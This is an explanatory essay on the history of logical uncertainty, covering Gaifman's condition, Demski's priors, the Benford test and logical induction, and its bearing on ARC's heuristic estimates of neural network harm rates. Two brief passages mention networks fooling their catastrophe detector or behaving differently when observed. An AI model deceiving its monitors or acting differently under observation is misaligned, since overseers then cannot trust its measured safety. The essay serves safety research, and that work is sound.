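# From logical uncertainty to heuristic arguments about neural networks: what was inherited

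## Uncertainty about settled mathematical facts, and why a neural network's behavior is one of them

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim that logic or computation already settles, but that the reasoner has not worked out. Examples include an unproved conjecture about prime numbers and the output of a program that nobody has had time to run. According to *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the recognition that probability theory cannot handle this kind of uncertainty dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

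Two organizations in Berkeley, California, have done much of the recent work on logical uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied it as part of agent foundations, a line of theoretical research on idealized reasoning and decision-making, and published its best-known result on the subject, logical induction, in 2016. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has a reputation for unusually abstract work, according to a visitor's account, *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). Since 2022 ARC has tried to formalize heuristic arguments, which are step-by-step derivations that resemble proofs but end in an estimate that further arguments can overturn. It wants to apply them to neural networks, the programs behind current AI, whose behavior depends on numerical weights set during training. ARC seems to be asking MIRI's question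 about neural networks, but it is less clear whether it took the question, or any of the answers, from MIRI.

### A far digit of π

In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski use the small example of whether the googolth digit of π is odd. (A googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros.) The definition of π determines the answer, but no computer can calculate that far, so a person who has to bet on it needs a probability. Fifty percent seems right, since half of the ten digits are odd and nobody knows a reason for π to favor odd or even digits.

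That 50 percent expresses a different kind of uncertainty from the 50 percent for a coin toss. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows what program it runs can still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may come from a coin toss they didn't see, in which case thinking won't help and they have to look at the coin. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and they haven't done the calculation. In that case they can resolve the uncertainty by thinking longer, without observing anything new.

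So the uncertainty belongs to the reasoner. A laptop can compute the 87,653rd digit quickly, and anyone who has seen the answer is no longer uncertain. In harder cases, Gowers (2023) observes, mathematicians hold unproved statements with varying degrees of belief. They are extremely confident in Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and, as of 2023, slightly less confident in the Riemann hypothesis. Such beliefs can also shift without a proof of the statement itself, even though the mathematical facts stay the same. When the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gap between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

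### Why probability theory does not supply the number

The standard laws of probability actually forbid the 50 percent. One of those laws concerns implication: if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ happens to be true. In logic, an implication with a true conclusion is itself true, so "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" holds. The law then gives

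P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ),

and since the left side is 1, the right side must be 1 as well. If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" makes P(φ) equal to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues use this little derivation to show that a perfect user of probability theory has to be as sure of a remote digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The only legal values are 0 and 1, and the only way to find out which is to compute the digit.

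We can also think of a probability as the share of possible worlds in which a claim is true. A coin lands heads in some worlds and tails in others, but the googolth digit of π is the same in all of them, so any claim about its value has probability 0 or 1. The theory therefore describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of everything it believes, an assumption called logical omniscience.

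Hacking, a philosopher who took up the problem in 1967, starts from the statistician L. J. Savage's complaint that a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with probability theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize. The usual defense of the theory, the "Dutch book" argument, makes the problem worse. It holds that anyone who breaks the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. But a bookmaker who happens to know the digit can guarantee a loss for anyone who is unsure of it, so avoiding every such loss would take omniscience.

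Logical uncertainty also arises outside pure mathematics. To learn from evidence in the standard way, a reasoner has to say how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true, which requires working out what the hypothesis implies. Bloom and Demski make this the main reason to care about the omniscience assumption, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of agent foundations problems, makes the same point about hypothesis testing. For example, a physicist who has no time to solve the equations of her new theory is logically uncertain about what it predicts.

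This is also why MIRI thought the problem mattered for AI. In comments that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy put online, a MIRI researcher granted that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not run on formal logic. But the researcher expected that any general AI would still face problems too long to solve by deduction, and would have to manage its uncertainty about them somehow.

One repair is to apply the law about implication only once somebody has proved the implication. Hacking proposed a version of this, and so did Christiano in 2014, seven years before founding ARC. It removes the contradiction, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open what probability to use before there is a proof, which was the original question.

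### A network's failure rate is a number of the same kind

Take the question "how often does this network produce a harmful output on this input distribution?" In Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) it appears with three ingredients. M is the network with its weights fixed, so that each input x gives an output M(x). C is a second program, a catastrophe detector, which reads an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. D is a probability distribution over inputs. The harm rate is the average of C(M(x)) over D:

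E[C(M(x))] = the sum, over every possible x, of D(x) × C(M(x)).

Every term in that sum has a definite value. (If the network picks its words partly at random, the random bits can count as part of x.) Once M, C and D are specified, the harm rate is as settled as a digit of π and doesn't depend on any further facts about the outside world.

However, nobody can add up the sum. Even if the input were only 100 bits long, far shorter than an ordinary message to a chatbot, there would be about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and a machine that tested a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years. A general shortcut is also unlikely. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* shows that it is coNP-hard to decide whether any input of a certain form to a small logical circuit leads to an output of the same form. A fast method for all such circuits would also give a fast way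 to confirm that an arbitrary logical puzzle has no solution, and computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Conversely, many mathematical claims can be restated as claims about circuits. ARC's example is Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose a circuit takes five numbers k, p, q, a and b and outputs 1 when p + q = 2k and ab equals neither p nor q. The conjecture is then that for every k above 1 there are p and q for which the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1. Strictly, this requires a family of circuits, one for each size of k.

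A harm rate of one in a million is a frequency, which is a fact about M, C and D, whereas logical uncertainty concerns what a reasoner should believe about that frequency before knowing it. The question about the digit of π had a yes-or-no answer, but the harm rate is a quantity, so the reasoner needs a best guess at its value. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), which introduced ARC's heuristic estimators, treats the yes-or-no case as a special case of estimating a quantity. If a true claim scores 1 and a false one scores 0, a claim's probability is the best guess at its score.

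The comparison with π is imperfect because of D and C. Real inputs do not come from a distribution that anyone has written down. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice can't be deduced and has to be measured. It also can't be proved that C's definition of catastrophe matches anyone else's, and a network more capable than its detector might learn to fool it. The practical question therefore mixes empirical and logical uncertainty, as most practical questions do. Once D and C are chosen, the remaining problem is mathematical and still hard.

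### Proof, sampling and estimates from structure

A proof that the harm rate lies below some bound would be best, because no later discovery could undo it. But the proof would have to rule out every coincidence and hidden correlation inside the network that might raise the rate. Christiano and colleagues expect formal proof to be impossible for the complex questions that modern machine learning raises. Until someone finds a proof, a proof checker provides no answer, which is of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model.

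In practice, people estimate a network's failure rate by sampling. They draw inputs from D at random, run the network, and count the failures. This requires no understanding of the network. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that if a thousand random inputs all give the same output, that is more convincing than any argument from structure, because no overlooked consideration can undermine it. But sampling works poorly for rare failures, since seeing even one takes about 1/p samples when the failure rate is p. After a million samples with no failures, the rate could still be as high as three in a million at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a system that answers a billion requests would fail about 3,000 times.

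The remaining approach is to estimate the rate from the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which inspecting the detector shows that it outputs 1 only when three conditions all hold, each of which has probability one in a million. If the structure of the network and of D also shows that the conditions are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives a harm rate of 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to reach that figure, but estimating the three probabilities separately needs only about 3 million.

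The example is deliberately simple, and its estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true rate would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. In the example someone has established independence, but ARC often has to assume it in its heuristic arguments and revise the estimate when a reason for correlation turns up. Such an estimate takes less work than a proof because it reflects only the correlations that somebody has noticed so far, and it can be badly wrong for the same reason.

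### Inductive and deductive estimation

Sampling and structural estimation also rest on different kinds of inference. Sampling is inductive because it assumes that unseen cases resemble observed ones, while structural estimation is deductive because it derives the answer from the definition of the thing in question. The two can agree on the probability that a digit of π is a 7. One person counts the first million digits, finds that about a tenth are 7s, and extrapolates. Another finds nothing in the definition of π that would favor a 7 and also says 10 percent.

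Inductive and deductive estimates differ in an example from *Competing with sampling*. A function takes n-bit inputs, and a crude argument from its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. The inductive estimate is now 1. The deductive estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because a hundred of the 2ⁿ terms in the average are now known to be 1 and the rest keep their default value of 0. For n = 100, this is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

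The sensible bet is 1, and ARC does not deny it. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic reasoning to use both kinds of inference. They defend the odd answer by arguing that a function that always returned 1 would do so for some reason in its structure, and that a deductive estimator given an explanation of that reason would then return 1 too. This assumes that such explanations exist and are short enough to use, which is a conjecture.

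Christiano and colleagues picture the difference between deduction and sampling as one of direction. A circuit's definition entails certain facts about it, and those facts shape its outputs. Deduction starts from the definition and works toward the outputs, while sampling starts from the outputs and infers that some such fact must be shaping them, without learning which. They show that the distinction does not depend on random numbers, since sampling with a fixed, random-looking list of inputs is fully deterministic but still extrapolates from seen cases to unseen ones. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of either term.

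ARC accepts the handicap of deduction partly because sampling doesn't explain why the network behaves as it does. Sampling would give the same estimate for a deliberately scrambled copy of the program that behaves the same way. ARC's other reason is that training has pushed the network hard toward behavior that looks good to people, and quite possibly toward behavior that fools them, so its behavior under observation is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. On a fixed D, this worry has less force than it seems to, since truly random draws represent D with high probability whatever the weights are. The worry matters when failures are too rare to show up in the sample. Inputs that D leaves out are a problem for both methods, because a structural estimate also needs a distribution.

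### Descent and convergence

MIRI's problem and ARC's have the same form, but that alone does not mean ARC inherited its problem from MIRI. The two groups could have converged on it independently, since anyone who needs the failure rate of a program too large to check will run into logical uncertainty, whether or not they have heard the term.

Explicit citation is the easiest sign of intellectual descent to look for, but it is weak evidence on its own. Christiano and colleagues cite *Logical Induction* in a passage explaining how their aim differs, which shows that they knew the work but doesn't show what they did with it. Shared people make transmission possible. Christiano is the obvious case, because both *Logical Induction* and the 2022 ARC paper cite his 2014 work on reasoners who are not logically omniscient. But people change their minds when they change projects, and a founder's earlier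 interests don't automatically become the new organization's methods.

Reuse of a definition or a theorem is much stronger evidence of inheritance, because two groups are unlikely to write down the same intricate definition by chance, but both may have taken it from a third party. For example, *Logical Induction* calls a set of probabilities coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability and with logic. This notion goes back to the logician Haim Gaifman in 1964, so a later paper that uses it may have taken it from Gaifman instead.

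Reuse of a problem is the hardest test to apply, because two groups can also arrive at the same problem independently. It is good evidence of inheritance when the later group says where it found the problem or keeps a peculiar feature of the earlier formulation. The source is unclear for a footnote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which explains subjective probability as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power, who gives 50 percent to the trillionth digit of π being even. That explanation could have come from MIRI, whose logical induction centers on bettors with limited computing power, or equally from Savage, who was already worrying about bets on the digits of π in 1967.

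## Before 2016: probabilities for sentences of logic

Logicians had a theory of probabilities for sentences half a century before MIRI took up the subject. It starts from a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and a set of axioms. A function P that gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1 is coherent if it obeys three laws:

- P(φ) = 1 whenever the axioms prove φ.
- P(φ) = 0 whenever the axioms disprove φ.
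- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any φ and ψ.

A coherent P is a probability distribution over all the consistent ways of assigning true or false to every sentence. It must still give any claim about a digit of π a probability of 0 or 1. But coherence can serve as a target, because a program with too little time could start with incoherent probabilities and move toward coherent ones as it finds proofs. Most researchers before 2016 tried either to pick out a good coherent P or to find such a program.

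### Gaifman on infinitely many cases and limited resources

Coherence leaves a gap between a generalization and its instances. A coherent P can give probability 1 to "0 has property B", to "1 has property B" and so on through all the numbers, and still give probability 0 to "every number has property B". This happens when the axioms permit interpretations with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, because B can fail at one of those. Haim Gaifman closed the gap in 1964 with a condition that Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, extended to richer languages:

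P(every number has B) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 has B, and 1 has B, ... and n has B).

The condition seems natural, but it makes P much harder to compute. For example, anyone can check a single instance of Goldbach's conjecture, such as "100 is the sum of two primes", so a coherent P gives probability 1 to each true instance. If the conjecture is true, the limit is 1, and Gaifman's condition gives the conjecture probability 1 even if no proof exists. By the same argument, repeated for statements with more layers of "every" and "some", P must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. No program can compute those values, or even produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on them.

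In 2004, Gaifman considered reasoners with limited resources. One of his examples was Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. It is not, but nobody found its factors until 1903. Mersenne's belief, combined with his other beliefs about multiplication, implies that 0 = 1, yet he was hardly irrational. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) describes Gaifman's remedy, which is to assign probabilities only to a finite set of sentences and require consistency only along deductions whose steps all lie in that set. If the set leaves out the long multiplication that factors 2⁶⁷ − 1, Mersenne can consistently give its primality a probability above 0. The restriction permits his uncertainty but doesn't by itself determine how confident he should have been.

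### Learning that all ravens are black

Hutter and colleagues wanted a prior, a set of probabilities held before seeing any evidence, that would let an agent learn general laws. Their test case is an agent that has seen many ravens, all black. An obvious prior treats each raven as an independent coin toss, black with probability 1/2. The agent then gives the next raven a probability of 1/2 of being black, however many black ravens it has seen. The probability that the next k ravens are all black is (1/2)^k, which shrinks to 0 as k grows, so the agent is always certain that a non-black raven exists.

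Hutter and colleagues prove that two conditions together prevent this. One is Gaifman's. The other is a form of non-dogmatism, the rule against giving probability 0 to a sentence that nobody has disproved. The reason they work is short. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(all ravens black | first n black) = P(all ravens black) / P(first n black).

Gaifman's condition makes the denominator fall toward P(all ravens black) as n grows, so the ratio approaches 1. Non-dogmatism keeps the numerator above 0; if it were 0, no amount of evidence could raise the ratio.

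The two conditions can conflict at full strength, because a consistent sentence can be true only in interpretations with extra, unnamed objects, and Gaifman's condition rules out those interpretations. Hutter and colleagues therefore require a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some "separating" interpretation, where any two different functions differ on some object that the language can name.

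To construct a prior that satisfies both conditions, they list all the sentences that have a separating interpretation, choose one such interpretation for each, and give the i-th choice a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it is true, so the i-th sentence on the list has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)).

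No program can carry this out, since no program can decide which sentences belong on the list. Hutter and colleagues call the agent that would use their prior "fictitious" and leave approximating it as an open problem. Unlike MIRI, they asked how an agent should learn about the world when it can express its knowledge in a powerful logic, and they assumed that it sees all the logical consequences of what it knows.

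### Demski's random theories

Demski gave up Gaifman's condition and got a prior that a computer can at least approximate. His method builds a theory by endlessly drawing sentences at random and keeping each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it is eventually accepted. A provable sentence can never contradict the accepted ones and is sure to be drawn eventually, so it has probability 1. Demski shows that the probabilities also obey the other laws of coherence.

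For example, let N be a huge number, A the claim that N is divisible by 4, and B the claim that N is even. Suppose the program draws only from A, not-A, B and not-B, with equal probability, and can detect that A implies B.

| First sentence drawn (chance 1/4 each) | What can join it |
|---|---|
| A | only B |
| not-A | B or not-B, equally likely |
| B | A or not-A, equally likely |
| not-B | only not-A |

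A appears if the program draws it first, or draws B first and then A, so P(A) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Similarly, P(B) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8. P(A) is no larger than P(B), as the law about implication requires.

No program can always tell whether a set of sentences in a full logical language is consistent. Demski's approximation therefore searches for a contradiction for a fixed time t each time it adds a sentence to a theory. If it finds one, it removes the sentence and draws another. Once the theory contains A or not-A, the program records which, discards the theory and starts again with a larger t. Demski proves that the recorded share of theories containing A approaches P(A).

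Until the program finds that A implies B, it treats the two as unrelated, so each gets probability 1/2 and the impossible combination "A and not-B" gets 1/4. Once the search finds the contradiction, the sampled probabilities begin to move toward 3/8 for A and 5/8 for B. Demski points out that the approximation can therefore represent uncertainty about what follows from what, which the finished prior cannot. If a proof is too long to find in the available time, the program treats the sentence like an unprovable one and bases its probability on how well it fits the evidence. But there is no general limit on how long it can take to find a contradiction, so we can't tell how close the current probabilities are to the final ones.

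The probabilities also depend on which claims the language can express briefly. In workshop notes on MIRI's website, Hahn restates the process so that a sentence's chance of selection halves with each additional bit of length. Take three claims a, b and c, and let q be the claim that exactly one of them is true. Given q alone, a probability of 1/3 for each seems fair. But if a and q have short names, the program will usually draw them (or their negations) before b and c. Given q, a then has probability close to 1/2, and b and c have about 1/4 each. Hahn still considered Demski's proposal the closest to satisfactory of the earlier coherent priors, although it failed one of the conditions that the workshop was trying to define precisely.

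Demski concedes that the probability his prior assigns to "all ravens are black" does not approach 1 as more black ravens are observed. Some failure of this kind is unavoidable, at least for arithmetic, because no program can approach the probabilities that Gaifman's condition would require.

Both of these 2012 proposals came from outside MIRI. Hutter and two of his co-authors worked at universities and a research institute in Australia. Demski wrote his paper at a California institute with money from the US Army and Air Force. He modeled his proposal on algorithmic probability, which defines a prior over strings of bits by feeding random bits to a universal computer.

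### A probability function that can nearly describe itself

In 2013 Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google asked whether a coherent P could assign probabilities to sentences about P itself. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved in 1936 that something similar is impossible for truth, because a language that could define its own truth could also express "this sentence is false", which leads to a contradiction.

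A similar paradox arises with probabilities. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3", and suppose that P gives probability 1 to every true statement about its own values and 0 to every false one. If P(G) is below 0.3, then G is true, so P(G) has to be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 0.3 or more, then G is false, so P(G) has to be 0, which is also a contradiction.

The four researchers escaped by asking for slightly less. For any rational numbers a and b, they require that

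if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P then has access to its own values to any desired precision, but never exactly. The sentence G now has probability exactly 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(G) lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and to the same claim for any narrower interval around 0.3. But it assigns only 0.3 to the claim that P(G) is below 0.3, which is consistent because that claim is G.

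Yudkowsky (2013) recalls in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* that Christiano brought the central idea, a fixed-point theorem, to a week-long MIRI workshop. Each candidate P has an associated set, which contains all the coherent functions whose statements about P are accurate in the sense above. The theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, but it gives no way to compute that P.

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The result doesn't help a reasoner who is short of time, because P is coherent and therefore logically omniscient. But it shows that Christiano was working at MIRI on probabilities for sentences of logic nine years before the paper on heuristic arguments.

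### Christiano's report on non-omniscience

A year later Christiano, then a student at Berkeley and a research associate at MIRI, turned to reasoners with limited time. His report "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics" suggests an algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic and updates them on observations. MIRI's *New report* (2014) describes this algorithm as tractable, which the priors of 2012 were not. Christiano saw the main technical difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences or the ability to update correctly on evidence.

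Full coherence takes too much computation even without claims about infinitely many cases, since 100 unrelated yes-or-no claims already have about 10³⁰ combinations of truth values. But a reasoner who drops every constraint can be certain of A and that A implies B, and still give B any probability.

One compromise is to apply the third law of coherence only to sentences on a short list. Two applications of the law can then reproduce a step of deduction. Suppose the reasoner has P(A) = 1, and P(A and not-B) = 0 because it has proved that A implies B. The third law gives P(A and B) = 1. It also gives P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not-A), so P(B) must be 1 too.

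Such local checks also let some mistakes through. Let A, B and C each have probability 1/2, and suppose the reasoner is sure that no two of them have the same truth value. Every pair passes the check, since any two claims could be opposites. But three claims can't all differ when there are only two truth values, and a reasoner who looks only at pairs will not notice. (These examples are generic, not Christiano's own.)

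According to Garrabrant and colleagues' summary, Christiano applied the law about implication, that P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B, only to proved implications. A reasoner may therefore hold P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.3 until someone proves that A implies B, and then it must change at least one of the two probabilities. In this setting, a reasoner can change its mind when it proves something as well as when it observes something.

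Christiano also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure that constrains what people can observe, so observations can be evidence about mathematics. For example, whether 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime affects what a working calculator will display. Someone who sees the display learns something about the number without following a proof. A scheme that assigns probabilities to mathematical and physical claims together can handle this as ordinary learning from evidence.

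Christiano later led the research on heuristic arguments, and his report is the earliest work covered here in which he looked for an efficient way to assign probabilities to unproved claims. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, whose paper MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced, wrote in January of that year that there was still no satisfactory theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty.

### The Benford test

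The coherent priors don't help much with a question that needs a quick answer. In the toy case above, the claim that N is divisible by 4 got a probability of 3/8 only because of how the program drew its sentences. With the axioms of arithmetic and enough time, the claim would get 0 or 1. Someone who has to guess quickly should probably say 1/4, since a quarter of all whole numbers are divisible by 4.

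*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) turned this intuition into a test. It uses a sequence of rapidly growing powers of 3, starting with these two: 3³ = 27 and 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, and nobody is ever likely to find its first digit. The question is what probability to give the sentence "the n-th number in this sequence begins with a 1".

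Their answer is log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, which is the probability Benford's law gives for a first digit of 1. Under this law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The law is a theorem for the powers of 3. The first digit of 3^k depends only on the fractional part of k × log₁₀(3), and it is 1 when that part is below log₁₀(2). Over all whole numbers k, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. The sequence contains only some of the powers of 3, but nobody knows a reason why their first digits should be distributed differently.

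A program passes the Benford test if it answers within a set time limit and its probabilities for these sentences converge to log₁₀(2). Anyone can pass by writing 0.30103 into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a generalized test, which covers every sequence of sentences that looks like tosses of a biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Let W be any program that picks out some of the sentences within the time limit, let k(W) be its length in bits, and let r be the share of true sentences among the first m that it picks. There must be a constant c, the same for every W, such that

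|r − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m.

The right-hand side shrinks toward 0 as m grows, so no quick program can keep picking out sentences that are true more or less often than p. If the sentence at every tenth position were true, a short program could pick out those sentences, and 0.301 would be the wrong probability for them. The bound is looser for longer programs because there are so many of them that some will fit the data by luck. Real coin tosses satisfy the condition with probability 1.

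Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that provably passes the generalized test. To assign a probability to a new sentence, it goes through short programs that pick out classes of sentences containing the new one, and counts how often the sentences in each class have turned out true, as far as a limited proof search can establish. It also checks whether another program could narrow the class and change the frequency. It then outputs the probability that best fits the observed frequencies, with a penalty for complicated classes. The algorithm also passes the original Benford test if the first digits in the sequence form an irreducible pattern, which is conjectured but unproved.

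The algorithm is too slow to use. For the N-th sentence in a list of all sentences, its running time grows like N⁴ times T log T, where T is the time allowed for each check. If the list runs from short to long, N can be around 10³⁰ for a sentence of 100 bits, which makes N⁴ around 10¹²⁰. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. In the sequence of giant powers, the only two numbers that anyone can write out begin with 2 and 7, so the feasible evidence includes no number that begins with 1.

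A person who answers 0.301 uses the structure of powers of 3 and assumes by default that nothing special is going on. This is very close to the kind of reasoning ARC set out to formalize in 2022. The 2015 algorithm reaches the same number inductively, by counting similar cases. Both approaches succeed if they give a good estimate of a fact that is already settled but would take too much computation to work out.

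Coherent priors and the Benford test also deal with different kinds of pattern, which MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* separated explicitly in April 2016. A reasoner should recognize both logical relationships, as when A implies B, and frequencies, as when 90 percent of similar claims have turned out true. The 2015 algorithm does little to capture relationships. Its probabilities for a provable sentence converge to 1 as the sentence is restated with more and more double negations, but Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether they converge for a sentence that the axioms leave undecided. They left open whether any program could pass the generalized Benford test and also converge to coherent probabilities, which logical induction did the following year.

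## 2016: logical induction

In September 2016, Garrabrant and four other MIRI researchers published a single condition that secures both coherence in the limit and sensible frequencies for claims that look random. They call it the logical induction criterion, and a procedure that meets it a logical inductor. The criterion treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 70 percent should be willing to buy or sell a share for 70 cents. The probabilities meet the criterion if nobody can get rich by trading at those prices.

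This is a weakened form of the Dutch book argument. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can satisfy the original version. Hacking and another philosopher, Ellery Eells, had asked for a milder standard, and Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by letting the reasoner lose some money, as long as no trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk. They also consider only traders that a computer can run in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

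"Logical Induction" starts from a list of 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Its criterion and algorithm were designed to satisfy only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the paper proves that ten others follow. The remaining five include Gaifman's condition, which was already known to be impossible for any program to satisfy.

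### Prices, traders and exploitation

On each day n, a deductive process publishes a finite list of sentences Dₙ, which includes every sentence from earlier days. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The market is a computable sequence of price lists, and Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n. The aim is for prices to reflect, long in advance, what the deductive process will publish.

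A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy each day. For each of finitely many sentences, the strategy gives a formula for the number of shares to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formula can use all prices up to and including today's. For example, a trader can compare the prices of φ and "not not φ" and, if they differ, buy the cheaper one and sell the other. It profits from the inconsistency without any information about whether φ is true.

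The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price can't cause a jump in the trade. Otherwise some markets would have no workable price. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If a trader buys χ at any price below 50 cents and sells it at any other price, the trader is right whatever the price. But a continuous strategy that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must make no trade at some price in between, and the market can use that price.

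To measure a trader's success, we need a value for shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved. Garrabrant and colleagues use every value that is still possible. A world W assigns true (1) or false (0) to every sentence, respecting "and", "or" and "not", and it is possible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true. If the trader buys Tᵢ(φ) shares of φ on day i, its net worth in W after day n is

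the sum, over all days i up to n and all sentences φ, of Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)).

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds possible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A trader can profit even from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose it buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total, and the deductive process then outputs "φ or ψ". At least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

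### A trader that exploits a mispriced sequence

Suppose a program called prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms can't prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n". Each φₙ is a theorem, because running prg on n proves it. Assume that the proof of φₙ arrives on day 10n and that the market prices each φₙ at 60 cents until then.

One trader buys a share in the current day's sentence, waits for its proof, and then does the same again.

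| Day | Proof that arrives | Purchase | Net worth if the new share pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | φ₁ for $0.60 | −$0.60 |
| 10 | φ₁ | φ₁₀ for $0.60 | −$0.20 |
| 100 | φ₁₀ | φ₁₀₀ for $0.60 | $0.20 |
| 1,000 | φ₁₀₀ | φ₁₀₀₀ for $0.60 | $0.60 |

Each proof adds 40 cents to the trader's worst-case profit. The trader exploits the market because it never risks more than 60 cents while its profit grows without limit. It would still do so if the proofs came more slowly, because the definition of exploitation sets no time limit.

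A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price at 60 cents, or even at 90 or 99 cents, where a similar trader would still collect 10 cents or 1 cent per proof. The price of φₙ on day n has to approach $1, even though the proof arrives only on day 10n.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors exist, by giving an algorithm that computes the prices for any deductive process. The algorithm works in four steps each day.

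1. **List the traders.** No program can tell in general whether another program always runs in polynomial time. The algorithm avoids the question by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. If a program hasn't produced a valid strategy when its time runs out, it makes no trade that day. The k-th trader on the list joins the market on day k.

2. **Limit their budgets.** Each trader has one version with a budget of $1, another with $2, and so on. The algorithm scales down any trade that could push the version with budget b below −$b in some possible world, and it stops a version that has nothing left. This can't hide an exploiter. An exploiter's net worth has a lower limit by definition, so some version has a large enough budget to trade exactly as the original does.

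3. **Combine them.** The algorithm adds all these trades together, giving a weight of 2^(−k−b) to trader k with budget b. The combined trader can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. If any version has unlimited gains, the combined trader does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of those gains and loses at most $2 on everything else.

4. **Set the prices.** The algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader's trade for the day gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

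Suitable prices always exist. Suppose a rule adjusts a list of prices by adding to each sentence's price the number of shares the combined trader would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader's strategies are continuous, so is the rule, and a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only sentences that already cost $1 and sells only sentences that already cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The exact prices may not be fractions that a computer can write down, so the algorithm accepts nearby ones and tolerates a gain of 2^(−n).

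No polynomial-time trader exploits these prices. If one did, the combined trader's gains would have no upper limit, but the combined trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1 over all time.

A simplified market with only two traders, which have equal weights and budgets of $1 each, shows how the price moves. A new φₙ appears each day, and its proof arrives the next day. At price p, a believer buys 0.9 − p shares if p is below 0.9, and a skeptic sells p − 0.5 shares if p is above 0.5. Their trades cancel at 70 cents, where the believer buys the 0.2 shares that the skeptic sells. When each proof arrives, the skeptic loses 0.2 × 30 cents = 6 cents. After 16 days it has lost 96 cents, and on day 17 its budget lets it lose only the remaining 4 cents. From day 18 the believer trades alone, and it buys unless the price is at least 90 cents.

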